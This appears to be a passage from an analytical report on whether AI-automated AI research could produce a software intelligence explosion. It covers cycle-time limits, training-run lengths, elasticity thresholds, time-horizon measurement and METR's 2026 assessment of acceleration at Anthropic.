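In Tadepalli's model, there is no percentage of automated research, such as 90% or 99%, at which an explosion begins. People always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough and AI labour gets cheaper fast enough.

The amount of automation does affect when the acceleration starts. If AI can do enough kinds of task for the laboratory to use all its labour fully, a 1% rise in efficiency increases total research labour by 1% multiplied by AI's share of that labour. Progress therefore accelerates only when efficiency returns multiplied by AI's share exceed one. With returns of 1.2, AI has to supply about 83% of the labour, while with returns of 3, about a third is enough. With returns of 0.9, progress would keep slowing even if AI supplied 99.9%. If a company announces that AI does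 90% of its research, its progress could already be accelerating or might never do so, depending on the returns.

The model assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking at the same rate for each gain in technology. The last few tasks could be much harder to automate than earlier ones, perhaps because they involve judging results that take months to arrive. Progress could then accelerate for a while and slow down when those tasks became the bottleneck. If AI learned to do them too, the capability condition would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. Cheaper AI labour is necessary in both cases, which is another reason to measure it better.

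## How short development cycles can become, and how far progress can run

If AI research crosses the threshold, the speed and size of the rise in capability depend on how soon each new system can help build the next one, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out both factors, because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately and that A can rise forever.

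### Why a fixed cycle time rules out infinity

Real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research a step can last months. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions.

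Suppose each new AI system takes three months to build, and capability starts at 2 on some scale and squares with every new system. It reaches 4 after three months, 16 after six and 65,536 after a year. After two years it is a 78-digit number, which is still finite. Capability could become infinite by some date only if there were infinitely many steps before then or if one step were infinitely large, and neither happens with a three-month cycle. The same is true if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second.

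Ord proves that a loop of this kind has a singularity only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. When both conditions hold, there is a date by which infinitely many cycles have finished, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years. But the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit as cycles are added, so A never becomes infinite. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4.

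In the second example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, slightly less than 1/n, and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, while the total added to A grows without limit, so A reaches a singularity at the end of that time. If A starts at 1, it is about 3 after two years and only about 500 after a century, and then it goes to infinity in the last seven months.

The loop with no singularity is therefore far more explosive on any timescale people care about. The theorem rules out a singularity but gives little indication of how much AI could improve in a few years. Ord makes a similar point with a simpler case. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

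The theorem is more useful for showing what drives a singularity. A curve can get steeper because each step rises further or takes less time, but only shorter steps can make it vertical. In Solomonoff's example, each cycle takes half as long as the last, which is more than enough to make the curve vertical. Ord describes work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found that a weaker speed-up would also be enough. If the nth generation of machines designs its successor n² times as fast as the first generation did, all the cycles together take only 1.64 times as long as the first, but if it works only n times as fast, the total time has no limit.

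### Growth faster than any exponential

Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would be about 310 times its starting level after one year and about 80 million times after two. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no singularity because capability grows by a finite amount each month.

Growth under the law dA/dt = A log A also outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity. Ord suggests that this law might arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another, because each one's contribution might then grow with the logarithm of their number. Such growth would be a narrow exception if feedback were instant, but once cycles have a minimum length, it occurs in any loop whose gains grow more than in proportion to capability.

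Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough for a singularity. In the squaring example, capability doubles once in the first three months, twice in the next three and four times in the three after that. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, while the generation time stays at three months. A fixed delay in a continuous equation, like the half-year delay in the 2026 feedback model, rules out a singularity in the same way.

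### What sets the length of a cycle

Development loops in AI research vary greatly in length. In Ord's examples, an AI rewrites its own scaffold (the code that supplies a model with prompts and tools) in seconds, while developing a successor to the ultraviolet light process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that keeps redesigning its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes soon unless the model itself improves.

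Improving the model itself usually takes a training run, and training runs have been getting longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 leading language models released since 2020 that training time was growing by about 40% a year. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months would not be worthwhile, and that the trend would reach that limit around 2027.

A training run that has to finish by a certain date can start sooner and use more computing, or start later with better algorithms and chips. This tradeoff limits how long a run should last. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Together these rates make g about 1.4 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years,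 or 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that training runs would become shorter in an explosion. If chips stopped improving and algorithms progressed at ten times the present rate, the best length for a run would fall to about 33 days. A laboratory that trained for nine months would finish with a badly outdated model.

Other parts of the cycle may be harder to shorten. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and then receives a grade, so longer tasks mean longer training. The software engineer Goedecke discusses this as a reason to expect a slowdown, but finds that AI progress hasn't slowed much so far. Still, if one attempt at a research project takes a week, the first grade takes at least a week to arrive, even if extra chips allow more attempts in parallel.

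Evaluation takes time too, and companies or governments can decide how much. If they required two weeks of safety tests before each new model could work on its successor, the loop through new models would take at least two weeks. Designing and making chips takes far longer.

### Shortening the training runs

Eth and Davidson respond to the problem of training time by pointing out that better algorithms can shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient. A laboratory could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. It might also avoid new runs for a while by improving scaffolds, making small adjustments to existing models or finding ways to modify them directly.

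They argue that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, the length of a run could eventually approach zero. Ord's theorem shows that this isn't enough for a singularity, because cycles of length 1/n also approach zero, yet their total length is infinite. It would be enough for each run to be 10% shorter than the last. If the first run took two months, all the runs together would then take no more than 20 months, however many there were. But some minimum length seems unavoidable, and Ord expects it to stop the shortening early.

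Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow AI progress before then. Its median assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To keep up, training must also become twice as fast, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the fastest takeoffs most.

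A second calculation gives a larger delay. It assumes that software progress has just become about ten times faster, and that half of the chips continuously retrain the AI while the other half search for better algorithms. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
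|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the second calculation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer, compared with 20% longer in the first. The first assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short when the fastest phase begins. In the second, automation arrives while runs are still long. Training time would therefore slow the explosion more after a sudden handover to AI than after a gradual one. If runs still take about three months, Forethought thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months, unless improvements that don't need retraining are large.

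### Four phases ending in a plateau

Ord combines a minimum length for the development cycle with an upper limit on capability and gets a takeoff in four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. Then AI shortens the cycle, and the growth rate climbs. When the cycle reaches its minimum length, the growth rate stops climbing and capability grows exponentially again, much faster than in the first phase. In the last phase, capability nears its upper limit and levels off.

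Suppose every cycle doubles capability. The first cycle takes a year, each later one takes 30% less time than the last, and no cycle can take less than a month. The cycles reach that minimum after a little over three years, when capability is 128 times its starting level. If the limit on capability is a trillion times the starting level, capability could then double every month for almost three more years, so most of the rise would come after cycles had stopped getting shorter.

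How much a minimum cycle time slows AI progress depends on its length. If every cycle doubles capability, a three-month minimum allows a 16-fold gain each year, a one-month minimum allows a 4,096-fold gain, and a one-week minimum allows a gain of about 4.5-quadrillion-fold. Forethought estimates that better software and more chips together have recently increased effective training compute about tenfold a year. Three-month cycles could match that rate if each new system used training compute only 1.8 times as effectively as the last.

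### An estimate of speed and size

In a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most explicit estimate of how large a software intelligence explosion might be. Their simulation begins when AI takes over all the research at a company. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

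The first parameter is how much this speeds up software progress. Five AI researchers' answers implied a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked about it directly, and 28-fold when they judged each source of speed separately. Another estimate, based on researchers' guess that a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%, is 21-fold. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold, from multiplying a factor of 2.8 for more researchers by 5.5 for faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Their median is lower than the other estimates partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

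The second parameter is returns to research, r. They use their adjusted computer vision estimate, which has a median of 1.2. The third is how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. They set λ at 0.6 and assume that half of software progress comes from labour and half from experiments, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only 23%.

They are least confident about the last parameter, which is how far software can still improve. They assume that the first AI to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. A common estimate for a lifetime of human learning is 10²⁴ operations, so matching human efficiency would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 10,000. They allow for a factor between 100 and a million.

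Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Under DeepMind's scaling rule for language models, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per connection. If the same rule held for brains, a smaller brain with more experience could learn as much with 10 to 100,000 times less computing. Better teaching material, learning methods that biology can't use and direct communication between copies of an AI could each increase the gain. Multiplying these gains together gives 4 to 14 factors of ten, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 4 to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

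Together, the two parts leave room for 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. This estimate goes far beyond the evidence. The 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 is less than three factors of ten, and nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains.

Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew values for all four parameters and measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate. They assume that software accounted for half of that progress, so six years of software progress count as three years of overall progress. The last column of the next table shows a calculation made for comparison, which uses their ranges for the initial speed-up and the limits but keeps the pace constant until software reaches its limit.

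| Amount of progress | Time taken | Simulations | Constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The estimated chance of more than three years of progress within one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years is about 20%. The 60% figure hardly depends on the feedback loop. It nearly equals the chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, because the runs that accelerate roughly cancel out the runs that slow down. Any doubts about the researchers' guesses for the initial speed-up therefore apply to this figure too. The more extreme results depend on acceleration, which doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months and accounts for every case of ten years' progress in four months.

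About three years of progress separates GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. That much progress would be hard to absorb in one year, especially if it started from AI that could already do all of a company's research.

Davidson and Houlden found that adding the need to retrain models barely changed their results, but simulating a gradual approach to full automation raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. They attribute the increase to that simulation starting earlier, when software is less advanced, so returns are higher and there is more room for improvement.

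Several simplifications could change the figures. The simulation holds the stock of chips fixed, so it leaves out progress that new chips would bring. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute to one, and the initial speed-up could be much smaller if experiments were a tighter bottleneck than that implies. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the work to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risks.

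### Which limits leave an explosion large

In the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way to that limit. If the limit is 11 factors of ten away, progress accelerates only until training is about 70 times more efficient, then slows. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates until training is about 2.6 million times more efficient. So when r starts only just above one, the acceleration is short even if the limit is far away. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r could fall much sooner than this, or stay near its starting value until software is close to its limit.

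Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit on AI to lie just above human ability. People vary widely in ability, and humanity still gains from larger populations and greater specialisation. Ord agrees that the ultimate limits may be distant, but lists several that AI could reach first. Neural networks may be far from the best possible design and silicon chips far from the best hardware, and the AI that starts the process may have flaws that stall it early. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

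Training data could be one of the earlier limits on progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that laboratories now get much of their best data from people, as expert demonstrations or human-written software. People can't supply such data above human level, so AI would have to make its own. It already does this in some fields through reinforcement learning, and Forethought expects the problem to slow an explosion but not stop it. That seems most plausible for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, while progress in other fields could stall much earlier.

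The distance to the nearest limit matters more than whether a final limit exists. An eightfold speed-up in software progress gives four years of overall progress each year, or four factors of ten in training efficiency. At that pace, software with 11 factors of ten left could keep improving for almost three years. If only one factor of ten were left, it would run out in three months. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that an explosion would get further than that. In that case, a laboratory would get about a year's worth of progress in three months, then have to wait for more chips, better data or a new kind of algorithm.

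## How to tell a slow start from a lasting slow pace

An AI takeoff can begin with years of steady progress and then either become very fast or never speed up. Governments and laboratories would want to know which kind is under way well before any fast phase, but the early trend in capability is almost the same in both cases.

### Two curves that start together

Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every 12 months on one path. On another path the first doubling also takes 12 months, but each later one takes 93% as long as the last, as it would if AI did all the research and r were 1.2. The table shows how many months have passed when each path completes a given number of doublings. (The calculation uses the unrounded ratio, 93.3%.)

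| Doublings completed | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each takes 93% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 90 |
| 15 | 180 | 116 |
| 30 | 360 | 157 |

The accelerating path is only 2.4 months ahead of the steady path after three doublings, but more than five years ahead after fifteen. In the model, it reaches infinity at 179 months, just before the steady path completes its fifteenth doubling.

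Published doubling times are too uncertain to reveal the early gap. Over the first three doublings, the accelerating path averages 11.2 months per doubling, 7% less than 12. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for the time horizon since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161 days, or 18% below the estimate to 23% above it. The range is that wide even though the time horizon had doubled more than six times, from 3.5 minutes to more than five hours. On the accelerating path, the average doubling time doesn't fall 18% below 12 months until the seventh doubling, almost six years in.

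The choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the AI systems were the same. GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

An upward bend would appear first in the newest models, which are also the hardest to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the two ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart.

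Some of the error comes from the curve that METR fits to the results. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also points out that the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. That error inflates the time horizons of the best models most, so it could make steady progress look like acceleration.

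A clear acceleration wouldn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. But on any single measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so no single measure clearly shows whether progress moved to a faster pace and stayed there, as the straight lines imply, or is still speeding up.

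### The same progress on different scales

Even with perfect measurements, we would still have the problem of scale from the earlier chess example. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares AI benchmarks with a thermometer. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a very large gain in ability or almost none. Scores can therefore rank two models without showing how much better one is, and any claim about acceleration depends on the size of that difference.

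A time horizon can go to infinity while the underlying skill improves at a constant rate. Suppose an AI makes seven fatal mistakes, at random, per hundred hours of METR-style work, and developers remove one of the seven each month. Its time horizon is about 10 hours at the start, 14 after two months, 23 after four, 69 after six and infinite after seven. The first doubling takes three and a half months and the next takes half as long, as in Solomonoff's example.

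At the end of those seven months, the AI is perfectly reliable on one kind of task. Ord notes that it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system could be far better at harder problems of the same kind. Ord compares this to an early description of black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published equations that became infinite at a black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to show that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre could not be removed by changing coordinates.

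Changing the scale can also hide an acceleration. In the earlier example, where capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and so on, each doubling takes less time than the last. But the logarithm of that capability grows roughly with the square of time, so each of its doublings takes longer. A true singularity would still show up after taking logarithms, but nobody can observe one in advance, and growth could be dangerously fast without one.

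### The elasticity test

A better test is to measure how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next one. Economists express this kind of relationship as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

Takeoff depends on how strongly the pace of software progress responds to the level of software. This elasticity is p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. Nobody can measure it directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the three responses described earlier, each expressed as an elasticity: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to AI's capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. Takeoff requires their product to be greater than one. If they are 1.2, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the product is 0.9, so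 a 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of only 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For capability, they get 6.5 by comparing scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing used to train each model. This number depends on a convention in which each index point multiplies capability by about 2.7. A value of 6.5 means that making software 10% more efficient adds about 0.62 points to the index.

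The remaining elasticity, for research effort, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15% per index point. At that level, 10% better software adds 0.62 points. Those points raise research effort by roughly 10%, which improves software by roughly another 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the estimate of 9% per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did not speed up engineers at the start of that period and made them four times as fast by the end, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported. An average of 15% per point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold. At 9%, a 10% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of about 5.5%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

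This test does not depend on the scale of the index. If Epoch AI made each index point half as large, better software would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much to research, so the two changes would cancel out.

### How firm the 9% and the 15% are

Both figures could be far off. The fourfold speed-up is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold speed-up over the same 16 points is only 4% per point. Engineering is only one part of research, so research output rises by less than engineering speed.

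But an average over almost two years could hide a recent rise. Suppose the speed-up of engineers from AI grew from 1 to 1.25 times over the first eight points, then from 1.25 to 4 times over the other eight. The gain per point would be 3% in the first half and 16% in the second, so AI research would already have crossed the threshold while the average was still 9%. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

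The 15% threshold depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The threefold yearly gain covers only the first stage of training, and one estimate for the whole process is tenfold. If research inputs still triple each year, a tenfold gain would put the returns to research at 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of the calculation because it was probably still a small part of spending. If this compute made up a tenth of the total and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, the returns to research would drop to about 0.76 and the threshold would rise to about 20%.

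The 6.5 describes the effect of more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. This may not hold if many algorithms help only in larger training runs. In an extreme case, capability would stop rising once new algorithms helped only in runs too large for the available chips. However, laboratories may have found such algorithms because they kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work in small runs.

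The most useful new evidence would be a direct measurement of how much a better model speeds up research. A pilot study described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were no more than about four index points apart. The study also covered a single task, which suits AI because anyone can check whether a script runs faster. The gain across a whole research project could be much smaller.

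Even if a laboratory measured all three elasticities well, the result would describe only the present. Ord points out that their product could be above one now and fall below it later, or the reverse, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The measurements are also rough, and near the threshold small differences in the product lead to very different outcomes.

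### A temporary spurt

Growth spurts, described earlier, happen when AI speeds up only one part of AI development. If a training run has two equally expensive stages, a 1% efficiency gain in one stage at first makes the whole run 0.5% more efficient. Once AI has made that stage ten times cheaper, the other stage accounts for 91% of the remaining cost, so another 1% gain in the first stage makes the whole run only 0.09% more efficient. A laboratory could spot such a spurt early by checking whether the parts that AI has not improved are taking up a growing share of its costs.

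A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. If a laboratory's programs already run at half the speed its chips allow, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

There is some evidence that AI agents quickly run out of improvements they can find. In a July 2026 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Later models may get further. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable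 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based largely on a task of this kind.

The recent rise in time horizons may be partly a temporary speedup. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the rise to laboratories spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when that share is already large. If total compute grows fourfold in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once the share reaches half, it can at most double, and after that the compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute.

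### Acceleration in narrow abilities

AI's skill at improving algorithms could also accelerate while its broader abilities do not. Suppose the growth rate of software efficiency rises by 10% a year, but a given gain in efficiency adds 15% less to broad ability each year. Progress in broad ability would then slow by 6.5% a year.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. But that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

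*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would mean a delay more than a lasting limit, because 33-fold is about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each. Naam's more important evidence is that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could do grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

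Even an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might find a way for models to learn from much less data, or to keep learning while they work. Either advance could make the models better at almost everything.

### What to watch instead

The most direct sign would be how fast software improves when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. No leading laboratory keeps them the same, so someone has to estimate how much of the progress came from extra staff and compute. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. That estimate therefore needed a separate guess about AI's contribution.

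With fixed inputs, progress slows at first even if it later explodes. The next table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency takes compared with the previous one, for different AI shares of research labour. It is based on the research equation with λ at 0.6 and treats human and AI labour as interchangeable.

| AI's share of research labour | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 141% | 168% |
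| 50% | 115% | 137% |
| 83% | 100% | 119% |
| 100% | 93% | 111% |

The slowdown gets milder in both columns as AI does more of the work, so a milder slowdown is not evidence of a coming explosion. An explosion depends on whether the figure falls below 100% before AI's share reaches its maximum. A laboratory that knew its figure at a 50% share could already make a reasonable guess about whether it will.

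Generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, affects how soon a crossing would become visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the source of the feedback model with the half-year delay, shows that extra staff and money can't make the effects of an improvement multiply by more than the recursive reproduction number in each trip. If that number is 1.2 and a trip takes six months, the effects need at least 1.9 years to double. If a trip takes one month, they could double in under four months. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. More frequent product releases would not be enough evidence of shorter generation times, because a company can release models more often without using each one to build the next any sooner.

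Laboratories could also publish how they divide their research spending and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. The signs in the table are most informative together, since each can mislead on its own. For example, if the elasticities multiply to less than one, short generation times only make improvements fade sooner.

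| What to observe | Slow ramp with a fast end | Takeoff that stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress with staff and chips held fixed | Doublings lengthen by less and less, then start to shorten and keep shortening across most parts of AI development | Doublings keep lengthening, or shorten only briefly while AI improves one component |
| Generation time | Falls from months towards weeks, including the time for training and testing | Stays at months because training, experiments or safety tests can't go faster |
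| Automated share of research | People's share keeps shrinking by a similar proportion with each doubling of efficiency, including the hardest tasks | People's share stops shrinking, and the remaining tasks take up most of the time |
| Product of the three elasticities | Rises over successive models and stays above one | Stays below one, or rises above it and falls back as easy improvements run out |

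## What measurements up to late 2026 show

By late 2026, there was fairly strong evidence that AI was making AI research faster. There was much less evidence that this speed-up sustains itself, so that progress would keep accelerating with the same staff and chips, partly because every leading laboratory has kept hiring people and buying chips.

### The public trends

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, or growth of about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The estimated growth rate therefore depends a good deal on which years are included.

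The Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in writing before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% speed-up in the index to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in time horizons to that October. AI agents could do very little research in 2024, so progress at the frontier can speed up a lot without help from AI.

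A line rising 14 points a year from the 136.6 scored by OpenAI's o1-mini reaches about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, half a year ahead of that line. The lead is probably real, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 extends only about three points either way. But a single model above the line could just as easily be a one-time deviation from the same trend as the start of a faster one.

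### METR inside Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that laboratories use internally before release or never release. METR got data on such models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

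METR's access was limited to records and conversations, and it never tried the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

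Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic was concerned that this information could speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement about the removed material. Even the full text might not settle much, since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

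Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
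| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row's interval is wider because METR also varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

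Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. That pattern would fit a capability threshold better than a feedback loop. When the newer unreleased models are included, a lasting change of pace is the more plausible reading.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

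An alternative explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic's compute started to grow faster. Steady growth would not explain it, because compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributed to the earlier pace. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and "confidently" ruled out this explanation, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

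Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, that share would imply a pace of 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

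Laboratories use compute for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more compute for experiments, because otherwise their ideas would wait to be tested. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, a laboratory would need 3.5 times as much labour. If compute for experiments rises in step, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

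One could still credit AI with all of it, since the faster researchers were the reason to buy the chips. But the distinction matters more for a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on the chips a laboratory already has.

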